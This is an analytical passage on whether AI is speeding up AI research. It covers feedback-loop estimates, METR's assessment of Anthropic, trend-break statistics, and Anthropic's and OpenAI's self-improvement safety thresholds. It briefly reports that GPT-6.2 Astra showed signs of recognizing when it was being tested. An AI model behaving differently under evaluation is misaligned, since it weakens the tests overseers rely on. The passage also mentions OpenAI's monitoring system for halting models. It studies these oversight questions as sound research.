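| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.05 |

With the labor-only treatment, the loop is about 5 times too weak if the uplift is fourfold and about 11 times too weak if it is twofold. That range is nearly the same as Naam's, so the two sides could agree on the model and still disagree about what the survey measured.

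The labor-only treatment seems more accurate, since a faster programmer does not create more chips. But it could understate the loop's strength. The one-third share describes a period when AI agents did little of the research, but companies now spend heavily on running them. The treatment also averages over the same 16 points, so it too would miss a recent rise in that strength.

Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also cites evidence from OpenAI, where researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. Returns diminished sharply, though the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are available to run them. Researchers may also have used the extra tokens to choose or analyze their experiments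 better, which a count of experiments would miss.

Naam also doubts that large numbers of AI researchers would add much. In the tests he reviews, adding agents solved problems faster but did much less to help solve harder ones, and the gains sometimes stopped. Other forecasters assume the opposite. In a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues, software progress speeds up 2.6-fold when research labor doubles.

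Both could be right about different kinds of work. Naam accepts that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when their jobs are independent. Testing a thousand separate changes to a training program splits into independent jobs, but inventing a new way to train models may not. The loop's strength therefore depends on how much AI progress comes from independent jobs, which nobody has measured.

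Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. That alone would not stop the loop, because AI labor can grow faster than the difficulty does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and wide knowledge took AI from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. If Patel is right, the research gained per ECI point could rise abruptly, and an average taken before the rise would underestimate later gains.

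### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

AI companies have published many figures on how much of their work AI now does, but few measure research itself. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). That share doesn't show how much more the company got done. If engineers used to write 100 lines a day, Claude could now be writing 80 of those lines for them, or it could be writing 400 more while the engineers still write their 100.

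Anthropic has also reported that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was about eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For several reasons, this does not mean that research increased eightfold.

The first is that lines of code are a poor measure of work. An AI may write 200 lines where a careful engineer would write 50. And when a chart or a test takes a minute to build instead of a day, engineers ask for many that were not worth building before, so the average line is worth less.

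Coding is also only part of research. The table shows what happens if coding becomes eight times as fast and everything else takes as long as before.

| Share of research time that coding used to take | Increase in research | Increase if coding took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2.9 times | 4 times |

Even if coding had filled three quarters of the week, research would not have tripled. The calculation is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers won't switch to methods that use more code and fewer other inputs. But it also ignores the wait for experiments to finish, which makes it more optimistic.

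Staff surveys estimate the overall effect. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Anthropic's engineers had a stronger model and may be better at using it, but people are also poor judges of their own speed. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The AI tools of that time made them slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but no comparable trial has measured how much faster they now make an AI researcher.

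OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much people use its agents. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000 worth, according to Fortune (2026). Agents were working 24.8 hours for each researcher's working day, or 3.1 eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not mean researchers were 3.1 times as productive. One researcher can run several agents at once, and six hours spent on a dead end add as much to the total as six hours that produce something useful.

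OpenAI also reports a figure closer to research output, the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August, though it cautions that such data can be hard to interpret. It expects its researchers to spend more and more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. The Rundown AI notes that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. The amount of help matters more than whether any was needed, because an agent that needs ten minutes of help on a long task still saves most of a day.

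Anthropic has tested judgment more directly by comparing Claude's decisions about research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. This is better evidence than a count of lines, because choosing what to try was one of the tasks that seemed to need people. But these percentages don't measure how much each better choice would improve the research. If the two choices were about equally good in most cases, replacing the human's with Claude's would change little.

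Each of these figures has risen, which supports the view that the loop is getting stronger. None of them can go directly into the formula, which uses the extra research a company gets from a given improvement in AI. A company could get a very large uplift from AI and still be below the threshold if the uplift had stopped growing with each new model.

### What companies would have to publish

The range of estimates could narrow considerably if companies released information they already have or could collect. The first three rows of the table cover the gaps that Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli consider the biggest.

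| Measurement | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, for both training and running each new model | Whether efficiency returns are above 1 |
| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments, AI agents and data | How fast research effort is growing, and how much of it is labor |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes to discoveries as well as to code |
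| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | How much progress would continue if hardware stopped growing |
| Share of each research task that AI can do, updated with each model | How fast the human-only share is shrinking |

Anthropic has already done much of the work for the last row by dividing its research and development into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one. It published only overall shares, so Tadepalli had to estimate the extent of automation from METR's task times. The full ratings for several successive models would replace that step, the weakest in his capability estimate.

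The amount of research gained per ECI point is harder to measure. The best method would be for a company to assign research teams at random to a newer or an older model, give them the same hardware, and have judges compare the results without knowing which model each team had used. A one-point difference between models would be too small, because it would take a great many teams to tell a 15 percent gain from a 9 percent gain. If the models were eight points apart, the newer model's teams would be about three times as productive at the threshold gain of 15 percent per point, but only about twice as productive at 9 percent.

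Companies may be unwilling to withhold their best model from half their researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. The answers would be guesses, but they would help show whether to treat the uplift as a gain in all research or in labor alone.

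Secrecy is the main obstacle. Salvaggio notes that when METR assessed Anthropic's progress this autumn, the company redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors. Eth and Davidson proposed in 2025 that companies keep measuring their software progress and disclose the results to trusted outsiders. Growth rates and spending shares would be safer to publish than the research behind them, since a company can report that its software became three times as efficient in a year without explaining how.

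## Looking for a break in the data

If AI is speeding up AI research, test scores should eventually start to rise faster. Outsiders can look for that break in published results even when companies keep their research secret. But scores scatter around any trend, and two or three good models in a row can look like a break when the underlying trend hasn't changed.

### Fitting lines and curves

The usual procedure has five steps:

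1. Plot the logarithm of the measure against time, which turns an exponential trend into a straight line. The ECI already behaves like a logarithm, so it can be plotted as it is.
2. Fit one straight line.
3. Fit a line with a break in it, and a curve that gets steeper throughout.
4. Compare how closely each shape follows the points, with a penalty for every extra number it needs.
5. Use the winner to predict results that played no part in the fit.

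| Shape | Formula for the logarithm of the measure | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 2 |
| Curve | a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Hyperbola ending at date T | a − b × log(T − t) | 3 |
| Line with a step at date T | a + bt, plus c after T | 4 |
| Line with a new slope from date T | a + bt, plus c(t − T) after T | 4 |

The penalty matters because a broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, n × ln(E/n) + k × ln(n), where n is the number of models, E is the sum of their squared distances from the fitted shape, and k is the number of quantities to estimate. The shape with the lowest score is preferred. A broken line scores lower than a straight one only if it reduces E by more than 34 percent with 12 models, or 17 percent with 40.

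Even this is too lenient if the forecaster picks the break date by looking at the chart. Suppose the true trend is straight, and a test at any one date has a 5 percent chance of finding a break. Someone who ran ten independent tests and kept the strongest result would find a false break 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out the correction in 1993. In the simplest case, the threshold for the test statistic is nearly 9 if the forecaster searched for the date, compared with 3.8 if they chose it in advance.

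Having too few models after the supposed break causes just as much trouble. If a company's scores rise by 14 points a year, with random scatter of about 2 points per model, three models spread over six months could easily give a measured slope anywhere from 3 to 25 points a year. Progress could therefore appear to have nearly stopped or nearly doubled. Seven models spread over a year would narrow the range to 10 to 18 points, so a true doubling would stand out.

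### A warning from economic history

People have interpreted the long-run record of world output in different ways. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a growth model with random shocks to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. The best fit was hyperbolic, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. The economist Robin Hanson had already fitted a series of exponentials in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). In Hanson's account, output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years or so among farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era.

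Both shapes fit because the early record is too poor to show whether growth sped up gradually or in a few abrupt changes. Most of the ancient figures are population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a specific date, while Hanson's series has only two or three past transitions from which to guess when the next will come. He concluded only tentatively that a new era might begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

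Recent data don't clearly favor either shape, but they don't fit a hyperbola well. On any hyperbola that ends in 2047, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it should have nearly tripled between 1970 and 2020. Instead, growth slowed from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent. Roodman's model allows for shocks, so the slowdown doesn't refute it, but a model that is compatible with a fifty-year slowdown isn't much help in dating a takeoff.

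In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper published in 2021, William Nordhaus tested for the changes that an approaching singularity would cause in ordinary economic statistics, which is a better approach than choosing between curves. Productivity growth should accelerate, for instance, and capital should take a rising share of income. Most of the tests were negative. The few positive trends were so slow that they would take about a century to reach the levels his model associated with a singularity.

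Those tests used data from before modern language models, and economic statistics respond late. Later work has concentrated on what would happen if AI could do most human jobs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) and concluded that growth could plausibly be about ten times faster than today's in that case, but that high confidence was unwarranted. Nordhaus's method is still worth copying because he derived the signs from a theory before checking whether they had appeared.

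### The faster trends of 2024

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months. It also noted that doubling might have sped up in 2024 to every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster rate. At that stage, a cautious reader should have kept assuming a seven-month doubling time.

Measurements of later models confirmed the break. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, the leading model of February 2026 would have reached about two hours. METR instead measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the wide confidence interval was 5 hours. METR now estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or a little over every four months. Its estimate was already well below seven months before it enlarged its task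 suite.

The likely cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Companies had spent little computing on it, so they could increase it much faster than their total training budgets. That can't continue indefinitely, because a stage that uses 1 percent of the computing can increase its share tenfold only twice before it uses all of it. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A real change in slope can last a few years because one input is catching up with the others, even if AI isn't speeding up AI research.

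The ECI trend broke at about the same time. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose roughly twice as fast after a point in 2024 as before it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* written after METR's November report, argues that the break was in OpenAI's trend rather than the whole industry's. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, began improving faster, and led the field for a while, so its trend was nearly the same as the industry's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

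### Was Claude Mythos Preview a step?

The next apparent break came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line to eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year on the AECI, its internal version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old rate. *Over eight months of progress in two* made a similar calculation and found a jump of roughly half a year, after subtracting the two months that had passed since Opus 4.6.

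Todd thought at the time that the jump might have been a fluke, or that Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. He also considered that Mythos Preview might simply have been a bigger model. It cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

Size alone could explain the whole jump. If the training run was also five times larger, and the largest runs normally grow fourfold a year, Anthropic had taken about 14 months of growth in one go. By Tadepalli's estimate, larger runs account for a little over half the growth in time horizons. That makes the bigger run worth seven or eight months of ordinary progress, and two months of better software would have added about one more. (Price is only a rough guide to size, so the close agreement is partly luck.)

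If the larger-model explanation were right, Anthropic's smaller models should also have stayed on the old line, and later models the size of Mythos should have risen from the higher level at the old pace. Opus 4.7, which came out soon after Mythos Preview, fit this prediction at only 1 point above the old line. But the prediction failed over the following months. In November, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with different sets of models. The Mythos family had been rising by 27 to 29 points a year, and the Opus family, the next largest, by about 35. The Opus models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, but a one-time step up can't explain why both families rose about twice as fast as before.

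### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much of the later data came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal records from August 12 to October 29 and published their conclusions on November 5. They saw training data, spending on AI agents, headcount, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and they interviewed about 15 people. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

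Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR gave these main findings:

- AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about two years of earlier progress in one.
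- Training compute had not started growing faster, so it could not have caused the acceleration.
- AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, though other factors had likely played a large role in late 2025.
- METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times, so it had little confidence in this finding.

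Unreleased models made an important difference to the fit. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three that had finished training between July and October. METR used the date when most employees gained access to put them on the same timeline as public models. Zvi notes that an earlier estimate without the newest models was 1.7.

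The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, which gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fit about equally well.

| How the scores are fitted | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with no step | 1.9 |
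| METR's other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay: a step at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay: the same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Ord: a one-off gain from Mythos's larger training run | About 1.4 |

Every row has a steeper slope after the break, so the best classification is a change of slope, possibly with a step at Mythos. The size of the change is much less certain. With Ord's slope, which Rodriguez reports, Anthropic would make 1.4 years of progress at the old rate in one year. Adding a step worth five months brings the total to about 1.8 years, so close to METR's 1.9 that one year of data can hardly distinguish them. If both trends continued, they would be about 8 AECI points apart by October 2027, a larger gap than the one that first drew attention to Mythos.

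There is also no clear sign yet of upward curvature. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again, and dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double. A series of lines, each steeper than the last, would be superexponential growth. But each new line would be based on only a few models, which is also how false breaks arise.

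### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's team subjectively estimated that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. Part of the public evidence is that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Rodriguez adds that early in 2026 Claude was doing almost none of Anthropic's research from start to finish, but by August it was doing about a quarter, under human supervision. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

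Other researchers gave different explanations. Two of the 11 quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people voted with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

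nostalgebraist offers the most interesting alternative. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later. Neither company had doubled twice, so perhaps both had gained from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up and that its earlier growth may have been unusually slow. This explanation would make AI's help unnecessary for the start of the acceleration. It does less well at explaining why the faster pace has lasted, unless reinforcement learning is still giving Anthropic new gains. dprkay thinks it already takes so much of the training computing that its share may be unable to double again.

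Most of the evidence that could settle the matter is secret. Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

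METR repeated the analysis with different methods, benchmarks and models, and nearly always found that the pace had roughly doubled. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on the result but came away convinced. These outside checks support the acceleration in scores more strongly than they support the claim about its cause.

The scores could also overstate or understate AI's progress. They cover tasks that are easy to grade, and Naam finds that AI's ability to do real work inside OpenAI and Google has grown much more slowly. Naam says little about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data. On the other hand, growth in AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

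### Why a doubled pace can come from a weak loop

METR's result doesn't show that AI has passed the feedback threshold, even if AI caused the whole acceleration. The threshold requires progress to keep speeding up with no growth in staff or hardware, and Anthropic was still adding both. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute, but not growth itself.

A loop below the threshold can double the pace permanently as long as those outside inputs keep growing. Suppose more staff and chips would improve algorithms by 10 percent a year by themselves, and the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. The 10 percent improvement makes AI better at research, which brings another 5 percent. That brings another 2.5 percent, and so on, for a total of 20 percent. In general, if s is the strength of the loop and the threshold is 1:

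long-run growth with feedback = growth without feedback / (1 − s)

| Strength of the loop | Long-run growth compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | No steady rate, because growth keeps speeding up |

Anthropic's overall progress comes partly from larger training runs, so its algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than its overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. If that were the new steady rate and AI were the only cause, the loop's strength would be 0.6 to 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' figures implied a strength of about 0.56 when they included the whole fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey. Both calculations are rough, but they show that METR's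 finding is compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion. She assumes that experiments and labor matter equally to research, so she squares the gain in algorithms to find the gain in labor. If algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster, the gain in labor is 4 to 9 times. Because ideas get harder to find, that gain must keep growing just to hold the new pace, and she puts it at about 10 times today. She notes that this is close to the 12 that staff reported. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

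The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. If labor accounts for a third of research instead of half, the calculation uses a cube instead of a square, and the starting range becomes 8 to 27. A lasting doubling does require a growing uplift, as Cotra says, but the uplift also grows in a loop below the threshold, because the AI keeps improving. Her extrapolation depends on the uplift growing fast enough to raise the pace again, which one change of slope can't establish.

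Continued acceleration would be better evidence. At 27 AECI points a year, a steady trend would add about 14 points in six months and 27 in a year. If the pace doubled again over that year, the gains would be about 16 points in six months and 39 in a year. The difference at six months could easily be noise, but the difference at one year would be hard to miss. Forecasters would still have to check that Anthropic hadn't bought chips or hired researchers faster during the year.

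The most direct test would be for a company to give one research group the same staff and chips through several generations of AI, and record how long each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes. If the doubling times got shorter, for example from six months to five and then four, that would be evidence that the loop had passed the threshold. Times that lengthened from three months to four and then five would mean that AI had given the group a large boost, but that the difficulty of finding new ideas was growing faster than AI was improving.

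Anthropic may publish more of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on November 5 co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's analysis of its speed of progress "in the coming weeks". Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said further reports would follow. The promised analysis does not appear to have come out by early December.

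## Writing a threshold that someone can declare crossed

Anthropic could tell investors in November that it had met a threshold because it had written one down two years earlier. Several AI companies publish safety policies that require stricter safeguards once their models have certain abilities, including the ability to automate AI research. A company writing such a requirement has to describe the transition precisely enough for someone to say whether it has happened.

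### Anthropic's successive definitions

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that links its models' abilities to its safeguards. The trigger for AI research has changed several times:

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that fully automates entry-level research work, or that dramatically speeds up effective scaling |
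| 2.1 | March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels, with a number for the speed-up: about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, but explicitly about AI capabilities as a whole and not the productivity of researchers |

The entry-level test depends on the word "fully". An AI that does 95 percent of a junior researcher's job fails it, even if the remaining 5 percent takes a colleague ten minutes a day. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

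Version 2.1 had the most exact definition. Anthropic estimated how fast effective compute had grown between 2018 and early 2024, then asked for two years of that growth in one:

1. The computing used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year.
2. Better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold.
3. Improvements made after the main training run were worth roughly 3-fold, by an informal estimate.
4. Multiplying the three gives about 35-fold a year. Two such years give 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

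Squaring the yearly figure also squares any error in it. If the informal estimate should have been 2 instead of 3, the threshold falls to about 550-fold, and if it should have been 4.5, the threshold rises to 2,800-fold. Genewein and colleagues put the yearly growth of effective compute at only about tenfold, so two years of growth in one year would be 100-fold by their estimate. A company that measured 300-fold growth would be well past that threshold but short of even the 550-fold one. The threshold is usable only if the same method produces both the baseline and the new measurement.

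Version 3.0 kept the idea without the number. Readers then pointed out that doubling "the rate of progress" could mean doubling the growth of AI's capabilities or doubling what each researcher gets done. Version 3.1 specified the growth of capabilities. Anthropic listed no change to this threshold in version 3.2 in April or version 3.3 in May. Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock market listing this autumn that it was considering a further update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

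A company can move a threshold if it can rewrite the policy that defines it. Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had reached the third level while the fourth still lacked the promised "warning sign evaluations". Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy defined the abilities that would require the fourth.

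The consequences of crossing a threshold have also loosened. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could release a model that had passed a threshold only after it had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the current version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and the public has to trust the company's judgment. That description seems fair, but a policy nobody could revise would have kept the 1,000-fold figure, which was an informal estimate.

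### How one company can pass and fail at once

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic has enough numbers to try out the different readings of "twice as fast". Each row of the table is based on a slightly different one.

| What has to double | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of staff, as they report it themselves | 12 times | Passes easily |
| Growth in AI capability since October 2025, whatever the cause | 1.9 times | Just fails |
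| The same growth, counting only the part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI | 1.7 times | Fails |
| The same growth, if METR's comparison period was already 1.5 times as fast as 2018 to 2024 | 2.9 times | Passes |

The third row uses METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up. Since 80 percent of 0.9 is about 0.7, the result is 1.7 times the old rate. The 1.5 in the last row is only an illustration. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to 2018 to 2024. If progress had already picked up by 2024, as the ECI suggests for the industry as a whole, METR's baseline rate is too fast for the policy's purposes and its multiple is too low.

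The threshold would have been crossed far earlier under the productivity reading than under the others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that AI's code is as good and as concise as people's. But if labor accounts for only a third of research effort, productivity would have to rise eightfold to double the total. A policy that didn't specify which reading it used could therefore take effect a generation of models too early or too late.

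The length of time over which progress is measured also matters. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, reports that when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it estimated a speed-up of 1.86 to 4.28 times, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the series of models. The top estimate described only the two months since Opus 4.6. Two months at 4.28 times the old rate plus ten months at the old rate come to about 18.6 months of progress in a year, which is short of the 24 the policy requires. A forecaster who projected the two-month pace forward would have declared the threshold crossed, but one who waited for a full year of results would not.

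### What the outside reviewers decided

Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's judgments about automated research twice this year. In the first review, METR examined the company's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

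Much of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative. METR's more basic objection was that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

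METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic therefore reached the right answer by a method that could as easily have given a wrong one, which is a serious flaw in a procedure meant to work for the next model too.

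The review also lagged behind model development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* covers the February report with the revisions Anthropic was expected to make after late April. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that neither the report nor the review covered.

METR's objection about partial automation looks stronger now than when METR raised it. Anthropic's older policy separated automation from acceleration, with the automation of entry-level work at the lower level and dramatic acceleration at the higher one. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's pace of model improvement had roughly doubled by autumn, although AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people,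 so a company that watched only for full automation would have missed it.

Anthropic's position changed quickly. In August, it did not believe its models had reached the threshold of making two years of progress in one. A few days before METR published, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. It had not found that any current model had crossed it, but was still evaluating the data. Rodriguez explains that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

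Zvi quotes a comment from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed. McCandlish, replying for Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The official answer had changed from "not reached" to "reached" in less than three months, although METR dates the change of pace to October 2025. Anthropic has acknowledged to investors that it did not always recognize past accelerations immediately and might miss future ones. Some skeptics think the threshold was declared crossed too readily. *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions critics who point to the heavy redactions or who think that spending on computing explains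 Anthropic's progress. METR did rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but most readers cannot check the rest of the evidence, so whether they believe the threshold was crossed depends on whom they trust.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This standard is close to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected.

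OpenAI's Critical threshold, as quoted in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is crossed if either of two conditions is met. The first is that an AI agent outperforms the best human research scientists. The second is that a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

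In April 2025, OpenAI determined that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach High. In September 2026, it declared that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which Fortune reports it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first such model the company had released to the public. The lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High.

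The decision drew on five kinds of test. The model had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster programs for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already-trained model on a fixed budget, and build systems for machine-learning competitions. Unlike a comparison with an imaginary assistant, these tests can be repeated. But someone still has to judge whether a score on any of them means the model is "as good as a mid-career engineer".

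In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi thinks the tests are good enough only when combined with experience using the model inside the company. He notes that Astra and Sol score very close together on OpenAI's version of the ECI, even though they fall on different sides of the threshold. Separating them need not be a mistake, since an index averages many abilities that have little to do with research. Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes any threshold based on test scores less reliable.

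OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. Release is a sensible deadline for biological weapons, because outsiders cause the harm. But an AI that speeds up AI research does so inside the company, possibly months before any customer sees it. OpenAI seems to have recognized this. Before letting more staff use Astra, it tightened the isolation of its research systems and built a central monitoring system called Control Room that can halt the models' work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

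OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Anthropic's 1.9 therefore nearly meets its own threshold but is less than half of what OpenAI would require. The length of a generation in OpenAI's example is also open to dispute, because it depends on which dates are used. The full release of o3 came about 19 weeks after the full release of o1, and a fifth of that is nearly four weeks, the figure OpenAI gives. But the announcement of o3 came only about 14 weeks after the first preview of o1, and a fifth of that is less than three weeks.

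*OpenAI's red line* objects that the framework never defines "generational improvement" or "several months", and that both tests come too late. The arithmetic supports the second objection. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone could declare the level reached. The other test was meant to give earlier warning, but whether a model meets it depends on the kind of science. OpenAI's models have settled mathematical problems that experts had been unable to solve for decades, while AI agents have done badly at open-ended AI research.

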